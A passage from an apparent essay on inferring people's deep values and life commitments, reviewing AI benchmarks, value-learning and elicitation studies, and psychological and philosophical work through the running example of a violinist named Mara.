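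Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families. On average, the models followed the value in 30% of cases, ranging from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Scores varied more between values than between models, from 51% for tradition to well under 30% for some others.

The researchers also tried two other prompts on a smaller sample. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because they often focused on the surface features. Telling them to generalise the deeper value raised it to 33%, though the best model reached only 44%. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores may not apply to current ones. The dataset is public, so developers can run the same questions on newer models.

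### Interpreting the score

As with Mara's 300 evenings, the examples fit both explanations equally well, so a model that followed the surface feature did not make a logical error. The score therefore measures which explanation the model defaults to. This would also explain why more examples barely changed the average, which was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 40.

The guess may even have been reasonable. Someone who has chosen frequent updates 40 times in a row may well want them. In the legal item, the two values are also hard to tell apart, because an assistant that fixes "potential communication errors" is preventing harm too. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting from the value is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. None of their human studies asked people to answer the test questions, so there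 is no human score to compare with the 30%.

The models' poor result is harder to excuse when they were explicitly told to go by the value. They then only had to work out which value that was and find the option that expressed it. A model that could do this would score close to 100%, and one that ignored the surface features and guessed would score about 50%. The models averaged 33%, so the surface features were still influencing their answers. Yet they did well on the tasks that the human participants had done, in which the values were named in the prompt. This suggests that they can recognise a named value but have trouble inferring one from choices, though the cause remains unclear.

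The benchmark also tests an extreme case, in which the value and the feature always occur together in the examples. Real records usually contain a few exceptions. The woman choosing doctors might once have seen a dermatologist who explained everything, and a good learner would give that visit a lot of weight. We can't tell from a low score whether a model would notice such an exception.

The benchmark differs from Mara's case in other ways too. Its users are synthetic and have no life outside the examples. Its values concern how an AI agent should behave, so Ashkinaze and colleagues left out those that Schwartz's theory classes as personal, such as achievement and self-direction, which are the closest to wanting to be a musician. They describe deep values as second-order desires. But a person can want to be honest without having decided what her life should be about, so a model could score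 100% on the benchmark and still confuse the two Maras.

### Values that usually go together

The correlations in the benchmark are artificial, but similar ones can arise unintentionally. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports one in a simulated road network.

In the first stage of their method, the learner works out what each value means in a particular setting, using comparisons of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. In the second, it observes an agent's behaviour and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much weight the agent gives each value. The total score of a course of action is the weighted sum of its scores on each value.

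In one of their illustrations, a driver counts travel time twice as heavily as fuel. A route through the city scores −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The totals are

city: 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4

so she takes the motorway, although it is slower and time matters more to her.

The researchers tested the method on simulated agents, whose true weights they knew. In a firefighting simulation, the agents had to balance professional practice against saving as many people as possible, and the learner recovered their weights almost exactly. The other simulation used 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai's network, and its drivers cared to different degrees about sustainability (using little fuel), comfort and efficiency (saving time). Here the learner reproduced each driver's routes perfectly but often got the weights wrong.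 For one driver, it inferred the following:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Inferred weight | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

The learner gave fuel some weight, although the driver did not care about it at all. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so the learner could partly substitute one value for the other. With these weights, it still correctly predicted 95% of the time which of two random routes she would prefer. Predictions for the other drivers were at least as accurate.

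However, a route that separates the two values can expose the mistake. Suppose a new road is 4 points better for fuel than the driver's usual route, 1 point worse for time, and equally comfortable. By her true weights, the new road is worse by 0.67 points. By the inferred weights it is better by

4 × 0.148 − 0.447 ≈ 0.15

so a navigation app would send her along a road she doesn't want to take. Testing on random pairs of routes will rarely reveal the error if few of them separate fuel from time.

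The learner also had better data than any real record. It inferred the weights from the drivers' complete rules for choosing a road in every situation, rather than from a sample of trips, so its errors came from the correlation in the road network and not from a shortage of trips.

The study also simplified the problem by assuming that someone had already listed the relevant values, that all agents understood them in the same way, that other motives mattered only in ties, and that a value's score is a sum over separate steps. A learner built on these assumptions cannot account for Alice's delays, or for a wish to stick with one pursuit whatever it is. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say they still need to test the method on real data about sequences of decisions. For Mara, someone would have to name "enjoying the violin" and "becoming a musician" in advance and say how far each evening serves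 them. Even then, if the two always went together, the learner could get the weights as wrong as it did for the driver.

### Preferences that change over months

Both studies assume that what a person values stays the same. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice when a preference changes. It uses language models to create 360 simulated users and six months of conversations between each user and an assistant, averaging about 4,300 turns per user. Occasionally, a life event changes some of a user's preferences. The user mentions the event but not the new preferences, though later conversations sometimes give clues. The test question offers five replies to the user. One fits the user's current preference, and if that preference has changed, another fits the old one.

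One simulated user, who runs a restaurant, likes the assistant to comfort her with stories and images after a breakup. Several events later, including a fire at the restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. The day before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". In the correct reply, the assistant gives her three steps for the next day. In the reply that fits her old preference, it asks her to imagine a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn.

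Li and colleagues tested 25 models on 4,245 questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% that random guessing would give. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five different models had all answered incorrectly without access to the history.

The main difficulty seems to have been using a long history at all, whether or not the preference had changed. Accuracy averaged 25.1% for preferences that had changed and 27.9% for those that had not, a small difference. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, slightly more than the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. This share depended heavily on which language model wrote the questions. It was 38.2% for questions written by OpenAI's o3, and 25.7% and 24.6% for those written by the other two models.

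Li and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that is more useful for Mara's case. They tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences and varied how much information they gave each model.

| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
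| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help, so the length of the history was not the main problem. Adding a single sentence that stated the new preference helped a lot, and a paraphrase that avoided naming it worked nearly as well. The models could often use a preference they were told about but failed to infer it from an event. GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong when the history stated the change, so inference was not the only obstacle.

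People could usually infer the changes. Three annotators read a user's old preference and what she said about the event, then chose her new preference from five descriptions. The majority chose the intended description in 87% of 60 cases. Their task was easier than the one given to the models, because they read short extracts and did not have to choose between full replies.

Li and colleagues tested five models with tools that search the history for relevant passages, and all five were less accurate than with the full history. One common search method found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking passages at random would have found it for 22.1%. When people write about a new job or a diagnosis, they rarely mention the preference that it changes. If Mara brought up her hand injury while asking about insurance, a search for what she likes to do in the evening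 would probably miss it.

To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This figure includes any changes that would have happened anyway. Most participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40.

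In the simulation, a language model generates the user's new preference, which takes effect as soon as the event is over. After a real injury, Mara might need months to discover or decide what she wants. A benchmark that always has one correct answer would penalise an assistant for recognising that she may not know yet.

### A test for Mara's case

A test for Mara could borrow from all three studies. The designer would simulate two violinists, one who plays for enjoyment and one who means to be a musician, and give them the same record of evenings, in which playing is always both enjoyable and useful for a career. The test would then offer choices that separate the two, such as an evening on the fun but useless violin game or on dull ear training. Both options should take the same time, cost the same and be described as equally attractive, so that none of these factors explains the choice.

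The learner would predict each violinist's choice and give a probability for each motive, at three stages:

1. **The shared record only.** The learner should stay close to its starting probabilities. If it becomes confident about either motive, that counts against it.
2. **Two revealing choices added.** The committed violinist accepts the year of bowing exercises and turns down the job in a town with no orchestra. The other does the opposite. Suppose each of these choices is four times as likely under one motive as under the other. A learner that started at even odds should now be at 16 to 1, or about 94%, for the correct motive in each case. If it still makes the same predictions for both violinists, it has failed.
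3. **The motive stated.** Each violinist says in one sentence why she plays. If the learner failed at the second stage and succeeds now, it can use a motive but not infer one. If it still recommends the game to the committed violinist, better inference alone will not fix it. A control group of records should get an irrelevant sentence instead, to check that the extra text does not change the predictions by itself.

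A model that always assumed the deeper motive would get a perfect score on the Deep Value Benchmark. Using both violinists also prevents this, because the model would be wrong about the one who simply enjoys playing.

The simulated violinists have clear motives only because the designer wrote them that way. A harder test would give the learner the records of real musicians, with their consent, up to a turning point such as an injury or a job offer, and have it predict what each of them did next. Its predictions should be compared with those of a simple rule based only on how often each person practised. If the learner does no better than the rule, it has probably learned the musicians' habits and little about their reasons. The test would need many musicians, because few reach a turning point in any given year, and some who give up the violin after an injury will do so for reasons unrelated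 to either motive.

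## Asking people to reflect

A record of Mara's evenings cannot show why she plays, but she could tell us, provided she knows the reason and reports it truthfully. Elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they value. It looks promising for life-level commitments because people can talk about injuries and job offers they will never face. Researchers have proposed several ways of asking, and some try to make people think before they answer.

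### A reward function made from a conversation

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, in which a language model questions a person and then acts as the reward function. In their first study, the person teaches the system what she counts as respectful behaviour. She watches a blue character collect apples on a small grid with four orchards, each belonging to a different character. The dialogue has three steps:

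1. The system sorts many recorded runs into groups of similar ones and shows her the most typical run from each group. She says whether the blue character behaved respectfully, and why.
2. The language model guesses which features she is judging by, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard, and suggests others. She explains which of them matter to her. If this changes her mind, she goes back to the first step.
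3. The system picks the run it is least sure about from a second set and asks her about it, repeating this until no run is very uncertain.

To find that run, the system computes the model's uncertainty as 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities the model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1, so the system would choose the first run for its question. It stores the whole conversation. To score a new run, the model takes the conversation and a description of the run as input, and gives 1 point if "respectful" is more probable and 0 if not.

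Blair and colleagues tested the system, which used GPT-3.5, with 21 people from the University of Waterloo. After a dialogue of about 16 minutes, each participant labelled 50 runs. The system predicted these labels with a balanced accuracy of 68% (guessing scores 50%). A version that collected examples and explanations without the reflective dialogue scored 59%. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid harming someone. The system scored 65% with the reflective dialogue and 53% without it. With so few people, the size of this gain is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 4 to 27 points). A small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own labels did worse than the reflective dialogue in the first study, at 59%, but better in the second, at 79%.

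Part of the gain may have come from the dialogue changing what participants thought. Several said that the examples and the system's suggestions had altered their idea of respect, and they labelled the test runs only after the dialogue. The system was therefore predicting a view it had helped to form, and it had a transcript of the conversation that formed it. The view is still theirs, but the accuracy scores can't show whether reflection uncovered a definition they already held or gave them a new one.

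The method is limited to a single task. It learns what someone means by respect in an orchard, but not how much respect matters to her compared with anything else. A designer could replace the runs with short descriptions of possible years in Mara's life and ask which she would count as a life in music. That would be a much harder test than the ones Blair and colleagues ran.

### Values cards and the moral graph

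Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask people about their own past choices. They borrow Charles Taylor's idea that a value is a criterion a person uses in choosing for more than instrumental reasons. Taylor calls people who judge their own wants strong evaluators. Suppose someone is picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend. She needs one that is open and wants one where they can talk intimately, but we learn what she cares about only from the second criterion.

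Their chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, asked participants what ChatGPT should consider when answering a contentious question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It then asked what they pay attention to in similar choices of their own. If a participant answered with a slogan, it asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect. If a participant got stuck, it asked for a story from their life or about a person they admire. From the answers it wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. One sample card, "Honest Exchange", lists precise phrasings and openings for the other person to share what they know. Participants could edit their card until they were satisfied with it.

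Participants next compared cards. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone stops choosing by one value and starts choosing by another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. They call the resulting network a moral graph. To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, which also counts indirect support. If some people think B is wiser than A, and others think C is wiser than B, both judgements raise C's score.

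Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans, half of whom finished within 15 minutes. Of the participants, 97% ended up with a card, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The process represented them well, according to 89.1%, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. These figures measure approval of the cards, not whether a card predicts what its owner will do. Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people's votes.

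The interview gets closer to life-level commitments than the dialogue about orchards does, because it includes questions about personal history and role models. A card for Mara might list "whether the phrase sounds the way I imagined it" or "whether I am readier for the audition than last week", which could distinguish her two possible motives. But each card belongs to a particular kind of situation, and Mara is never asked how much music should count against a family or a steady income. The arrows also record what a group thinks is wiser, which may not be right for Mara.

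In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) present values cards as an example of a "thick model of value", a structured description meant to distinguish lasting values from passing wants, addictions and slogans. They argue that a preference ranking cannot make these distinctions because it leaves out people's reasons, while free text is too permissive because anything can go into it. They imagine an assistant whose user says he wants to live healthily. By asking him questions, the assistant learns that he wants vitality and joy in physical activity and cares little about optimising his test results.

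They concede that such models are "still mostly theoretical", and they leave open whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI agent as users would wish. One of their criticisms of free text is that, after a long conversation with a language model, it is hard to tell what a person would have said unprompted from what she merely accepted when the model suggested it. This also applies to the values cards, because a chatbot drafts each card and the participant approves it.

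### One-step hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* proposes a way to limit this kind of influence. He starts from the fact that people have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone busy explaining an idea is not thinking about her taste in music, although she could describe it if a friend asked. Armstrong treats a preference as a judgement, of some strength, that one set of imagined situations is better than another. A hypothetical is a short event, such as a question, an email or something on television, that would lead the person to make such a judgement. She doesn't have to answer aloud, because what counts is the judgement she would make.

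Her preferences would then be the judgements she would make in response to every possible event of this kind over, say, a week. Each event has to be the first of its kind that week, because an earlier question could change her response to a later one. Nobody could run this experiment, so an AI system would have to estimate the results.

A one-step hypothetical raises an issue the person has never considered. Armstrong's example is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a surviving tribe today. For Mara, the question might be whether she would keep playing if she knew nobody would ever hear her. Armstrong expects the answers to depend more on wording and timing than answers to familiar questions do. When a commenter asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose, Armstrong replied "a bit of both". The proposal is theoretical, and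 he reports no experiment.

One-step hypotheticals can be about a whole life, since the definition doesn't restrict their subject, but the events have to be short. This limit protects Mara from a system that might talk her into something, though it also rules out the long reflection that matters on the dependence thesis. Her first reaction to never having an audience might just be alarm. A designer would do well to record her first reaction and her answer after a week's thought separately.

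### What a life story adds

If everyday valuations depend on a person's whole life, an account of that life should help predict her answers and choices. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this idea described here, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They built an AI interviewer that talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting with requests such as "Tell me the story of your life". They then gave each transcript to a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's 2026 revision) and told it to answer as that person.

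The researchers compared the simulations with participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and with their choices in five economic games played for real money. Participants repeated both the survey and the games two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own responses were.

| What the model had to go on | Correct survey answers | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
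|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| *Participants' own repeat answers* | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The interviews clearly helped predict survey answers, although other survey answers alone helped just as much (69.3%). They made no difference for the games, where simulations based on two hours of life story did no better than predicting the average choice for everybody (an error of 0.28). Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves, without showing how this affects their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

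The 2024 version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency after two weeks. With the revised results, the same calculation gives 69.4 / 79.5, or about 87%, for simulations based on interviews. But it gives 76% for simulations based on demographics alone, and about 75% for giving everyone the most common answer in the sample, so most of the 87% requires no knowledge of the individual.

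Much of what the interviews added was also not about life as a whole. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. They found the answer stated directly in the interviews for about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work without any information about what she wants her life to be about.

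Other tests of "digital twins", or models of particular people, have been less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 pre-registered studies with 164 outcomes, in which each twin had access to a person's answers to over 500 earlier questions. The twins' new answers correlated with the real person's at only 0.20 on average, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. They were only modestly more accurate than a language model without that information. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that in tests of judgement, twins behaved more like *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, than like people. Park and colleagues also found their models too rational in games, and richer interviews did not reduce the problem. Such a twin would presumably predict that Alice will write her paper on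 the first day or not at all.

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) comes closest to testing the question about commitments. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour, and they then answered 25 dilemmas in which values conflict. GPT-5 predicted their answers with 40.0% accuracy when given the whole interview and 39.2% when given no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer among the other participants was 40.7% accurate.

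To find out why, Su and colleagues had another model examine the 453 wrong predictions on multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that would distinguish the person's choice from the alternatives. In a second check, a model that saw neither answers nor predictions found relevant material for about half of all cases, but most of that material was weak. In those cases, people chose the option this material supported 35% of the time, while the most common answer was right 48% of the time. Yet the follow-up questions in the same interviews made it easier to guess people's personality types. Su and colleagues conclude that the interviews elicit "traits, not decision policies".

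The sample is small, but large enough to make a gain of more than about three percentage points unlikely. Participants answered each dilemma once, so we don't know how much of the error came from their own inconsistency. The dilemmas were also about everyday moral conflicts, not about what to do with one's life. Still, the diagnosis fits Mara's case well. If an interviewer asks for her life story, she may say that she has loved music since she was six and is very disciplined, which would fit either motive. Asking about the last time she gave up something she wanted for the sake of her playing is more likely to distinguish between them.

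Su and colleagues recommend asking about past behaviour in situations similar to the ones a system must predict. However, 26 of their participants also answered four fixed questions partly of this kind, including one about a forced compromise, and the answers did not improve the predictions. To help, the questions probably have to be very close to the decision being predicted. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges a related gap in long histories assembled from repeated surveys, which may leave out how long events lasted and what they meant to the person.

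Another option is to ask for reasons at the moment of choice. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey in which 1,376 people helped a Dutch municipality plan its energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices. Some explanations conflicted with the choices, as when someone supported a policy associated with sustainability but mentioned only money. Methods that gave priority to the explanation in these cases came closer to human evaluators' judgements of what participants valued. The evaluators were judging other people's values, though, so the result shows that explanations carry information but not that they are true.

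### Answers formed during the question

All these methods assume that the answer exists before someone asks for it. Many psychologists doubt this, and argue that people often construct a preference when they need one. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this with bets. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of 10 euros and another a 10% chance of 90 euros. Many people choose the safer bet when they can have only one, but ask for more money to sell the riskier one. The two questions are about the same bets, yet they produce opposite rankings. Baruch Fischhoff put the general worry in the title of a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*

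Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, is one account of how this construction works. A person who has to value something asks herself a series of questions, one at a time, such as what reasons there are for having it and what reasons there are against. She finds more reasons in answer to the first question than to the second, partly because the reasons she has already found make it harder to think of others. The theory was originally meant to explain why people demand more for a mug they own than they would pay for the same mug. Its explanation is that owners begin with the reasons for having the mug, while buyers begin with the reasons against.

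Johnson and colleagues had sellers and buyers of an object list their thoughts in order, and scored each list from 1, if every reason for the object came first, to −1, if every reason against it did. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers told people to start with the question they normally left until later, the difference between sellers' and buyers' prices shrank or disappeared. An interviewer who first asks Mara what she loves about the violin, and then what she has given up for it, may therefore hear a stronger commitment than one who asks in the opposite order.

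People can also fail to notice when someone changes their answers, an effect that Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg call choice blindness. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), they asked 160 people to rate, in a survey on a clipboard, how far they agreed with statements on moral issues such as government surveillance of email. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

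A later study is even more relevant to systems that ask people to reflect. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, altered people's answers to political questions in a similar way. Participants corrected about half of the changes. When they missed one, their views tended to move towards the false answer, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among participants who had argued for the altered answer than among those who had only confirmed it. Reflective dialogues also ask people for their reasons, so a language model's mistaken guess about a user's opinion could become her opinion just because she explained it.

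These experiments do not show that people have no real attitudes. Participants caught many of the changes, and an opinion about email surveillance is probably less settled than a commitment that has shaped someone's life for ten years. Mara would surely object to a summary that said she hated the violin. She might not object if "I play because I want to be a musician" became "music is how I unwind", but a learner needs to distinguish these two. The experiments also weaken the evidence for values cards, because people may feel well represented by a card that is partly wrong. Researchers could measure this by changing one line on some cards and counting how many participants notice, then telling them about the change afterwards.

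### Stated values and later conduct

A sincere and stable answer can still be a poor guide to what someone does. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz compared the importance people gave to ten kinds of value with how often they behaved accordingly. The relation was strong for tradition and stimulation, moderate for self-direction and some others, and slight for achievement, security, conformity and benevolence. One likely reason is social pressure. Nearly everyone helps their friends, whether or not they rank helpfulness highly, so helping is weak evidence of how much someone values it.

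Those results are correlations, but *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that changed what people intended to do. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so much of the change in intention did not carry over into behaviour.

The gap seems to depend on how far ahead people are planning. Tal Eyal and colleagues (2009), in *When Values Matter*, found that people's values predicted their plans for the distant future better than those for the near future. Their explanation is that people think about distant events in abstract terms, such as what an event would mean to them, and about near events in practical detail. If someone invites Mara in January to a summer school in August, she will probably think about becoming a better musician, but if the course starts tomorrow,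 she will think about the train, the heat and the laundry.

The study measured plans rather than actions, and the August event will eventually be only a day away, so it is hard to say which answer a learner should rely on. Her January answer is better evidence of what she wants in her life, while her answer the night before is better evidence of whether she will go. A system that only has to predict attendance can ignore the January answer. A system meant to help her carry out her plans needs both, and its designers should expect the two to differ.

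### If reflection invents the commitment

A sceptic could argue that asking people to reflect is pointless. If Mara forms her answers during the interview, and would defend different ones just as confidently, the system has learned how its questions affect her answers rather than what she values.

A commitment can be new and still be real. If Mara promises to play at a friend's wedding, the promise binds her even though it did not exist a minute earlier. Some philosophers think people also make larger commitments by choosing when their reasons leave the matter open. Suppose an interviewer asks Mara whether she means to be a musician, a question she has never considered. She thinks about it for a week and decides that she does. Although this decision was not her reason for practising all along, it would be wrong to dismiss it, because she may organise her life around it from now on.

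This reply works only if the decision is hers. In the choice-blindness experiments, a trick led people to adopt new opinions, and some of those opinions lasted, so persistence alone doesn't show that a commitment is Mara's own. It is stronger evidence if she keeps the commitment after learning how it came about, including which words the system suggested. Someone who learns that researchers swapped her answer has good reason to reconsider, while someone who learns that a question made her think usually does not.

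A system should therefore record when a commitment first appears and what prompted it. If Mara made her commitment in June, her practice in May is not evidence of it, and a system that used her June answer to explain those earlier evenings would misinterpret them.

### Checking the answers

Asking once is not enough, and asking again straight away adds little. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that Mara would say she means to be a musician if she is committed to it, and a 0.3 probability if she plays for enjoyment, because it sounds impressive. If we start from even odds, her saying so raises the probability that she is committed to 75%. The same answer again would raise it to 90% if it were independent of the first. But five minutes later she remembers what she said, so her second answer adds almost no evidence. It adds more after several weeks, when we can also see whether her first answer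 depended on her mood or on a good concert the night before.

The interviewer should also vary the wording, beginning one version with what the violin gives her and another with what it takes away, to allow for the effects query theory predicts. It can ask about next year and about tomorrow, and can sometimes offer a mistaken summary to see whether she corrects it, provided it tells her soon afterwards what it did. If her answers change with the wording, the system should report that she seems undecided instead of averaging them, because the average of "music is my life" and "it's only a hobby" may be a position she has never held.

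Finally, the designer should compare what she says with her choices that require a sacrifice. Suppose a committed musician is four times as likely as someone who plays for enjoyment to turn down a well-paid job to keep training, and someone who plays for enjoyment is four times as likely as a committed musician to accept it. If she told the interviewer that she means to be a musician and then took the job, the probability that she is committed would drop from 75% to about 43%. The designer also has to ask about her circumstances, because she may have taken the job to pay for a parent's care.

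A sacrifice made before the interview is stronger evidence of an existing commitment than one made after it. If Mara turned down the job two years ago, the interview cannot have prompted that choice, so the choice supports the view that she is reporting a commitment she already had. If she makes a sacrifice next month, she may be trying to live up to what she said, but the sacrifice still shows that she now treats the commitment as binding, wherever it came from.

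## Telling hidden commitments from absent ones

Suppose a learner has Mara's record and notes from several interviews with her but has found no life-level commitment. She may have one that has never affected a recorded choice, in which case a better test could reveal it. Or she may never have formed one. There may also be no definite fact yet, either because further reflection could lead her to different conclusions or because she is only now becoming committed.

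| Case | What is true of Mara | What a learner would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | She means to be a musician, but would have made the same recorded choices without that aim | Nothing unusual until a choice depends on the aim, such as the job in a town with no orchestra |
| Absent | She likes playing and has never organised her life around anything | Choices that follow pleasure and convenience, even when the stakes are high |
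| Unsettled | She has not worked out how much music matters, and could reasonably reach several conclusions | Answers that change with the wording, the day or the last thing she read |
| In the making | She is becoming committed by choosing and living as a musician | Early choices that don't fit a commitment well, and later ones that fit it better |

A commitment is hidden from a record if the record would have been the same without it. Mara could have one that her evenings don't show, because enjoyment alone would have kept her practising just as often. A record can also miss a commitment because it covers the wrong part of someone's life. Suppose she decided years ago to move back home if her brother's illness ever returned. That decision rules out some jobs and cities, but it doesn't affect which film she watches, and if he stays well she may never have to act on it. On Raibley's account,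 a person's values must affect what she does, but a company may not record those effects.

### People who never form one

Some people have no such commitment for a learner to find. In *The Life-Goals Framework*, Gloor treats life goals as optional and holds that people without them have only life plans. He says a life goal can give a life meaning but also brings responsibility, stress and the possibility of failure. So if Mara has no life goal, she hasn't necessarily overlooked something. She also need not be one of Frankfurt's wantons, because she can disapprove of a craving without having decided what her life should be about.

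Gloor's definition is demanding, though, and many people who have no life goal in his sense still have life-level commitments. The hospital doctor in his example doesn't try to save as many lives as possible over her career, but she has probably chosen where to live and how to spend her thirties with medicine in mind. A learner that ignored these commitments would predict her choices badly.

He also describes people who seem to have a life goal but mainly protect their belief that they have one, while unconsciously serving other needs. If Mara were like this, she might tell her friends about the auditions she is preparing for but find a good reason to skip each one. In an interview she would sincerely describe herself as a committed musician.

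Conversely, a person can have commitments without having a story to tell about her life. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the philosopher Galen Strawson attacked the popular claims that people naturally experience their lives as stories and that they need to do so to live well. He distinguished "Diachronic" people, who feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future, from "Episodic" people like himself, who have little sense of this. Episodic people know that they have a past, but they do not feel that it happened to the self they are now.

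Strawson relied mostly on his own experience and on writers he considered Episodic, so we can't learn from his essay how common such people are. But a few clear cases are enough to refute a claim about everybody. They also matter for interviews. Park and colleagues' interviewer began by asking for the story of a person's life, and an Episodic Mara might answer briefly and without much interest, yet she could still be devoted to the violin. Strawson points out that a musician's past practice can shape her playing without her remembering any of it.

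Psychologists have tried to measure purpose with questionnaires. In the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, which Michael Steger and colleagues published in 2006, people rate statements such as "My life has a clear sense of purpose" on a seven-point scale. Other statements measure whether they are looking for a purpose, since people can have one and still be looking. According to an often-quoted figure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about four in ten American adults have not discovered a satisfying purpose in life. This figure includes people who gave a neutral answer, so it overstates how many would say they have none.

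The figure is also a poor guide to how likely Mara is to have a commitment to music. A person can report a strong sense of purpose because of her faith or her children and play the violin just for fun, and someone who would give up any job for her brother might never call that a purpose. The questionnaire covers how people feel about their lives but not what they have given up. Most people would also probably prefer to say that their life has a purpose.

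### Reflection that could end in several places

Asking what Mara would value if she knew all the facts and had thought everything through may not fully settle what she values. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that nobody can rely entirely on an idealised self in this way, and that people partly have to create themselves through their choices.

One difficulty is that the result of reflection may depend on which experiences it includes and in what order. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Before reading it, she might call the effect brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that the book had shown her a better way to live. It is unclear whether her ideal reflection should include it. Similarly, Mara might decide to become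 a soloist if she spends one summer with touring musicians and the next teaching children, but a teacher if the order is reversed.

Mara also can't simply pick the right way to reflect. She may be as torn about that now as she is about music, and she can't defer to an ideally reflective Mara without already knowing which of the possible Maras that is.

Even so, different ways of reflecting may agree on a good deal. Carlsmith doubts that many of the people he could become by reflecting would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Perhaps all sensible ways of reflecting lead Mara to a life with music in it, and differ only on whether she should perform, teach or play with friends. A learner could then report the shared conclusion with confidence and leave the rest open, which would be more accurate than giving a single best guess.

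Gloor also expects that reflection will not give some people a clear answer, and his account of how people choose explains why they may not notice. Once a person commits to a demanding goal, she starts to see its difficulties as part of what makes it meaningful. If she decides against the goal, she starts to value the freedom she has kept. He thinks she can end up on either side, depending on which one gains momentum. So Mara being content with her decision at 40 does not show that the opposite decision would have been a mistake, because she might have been just as content with that one.

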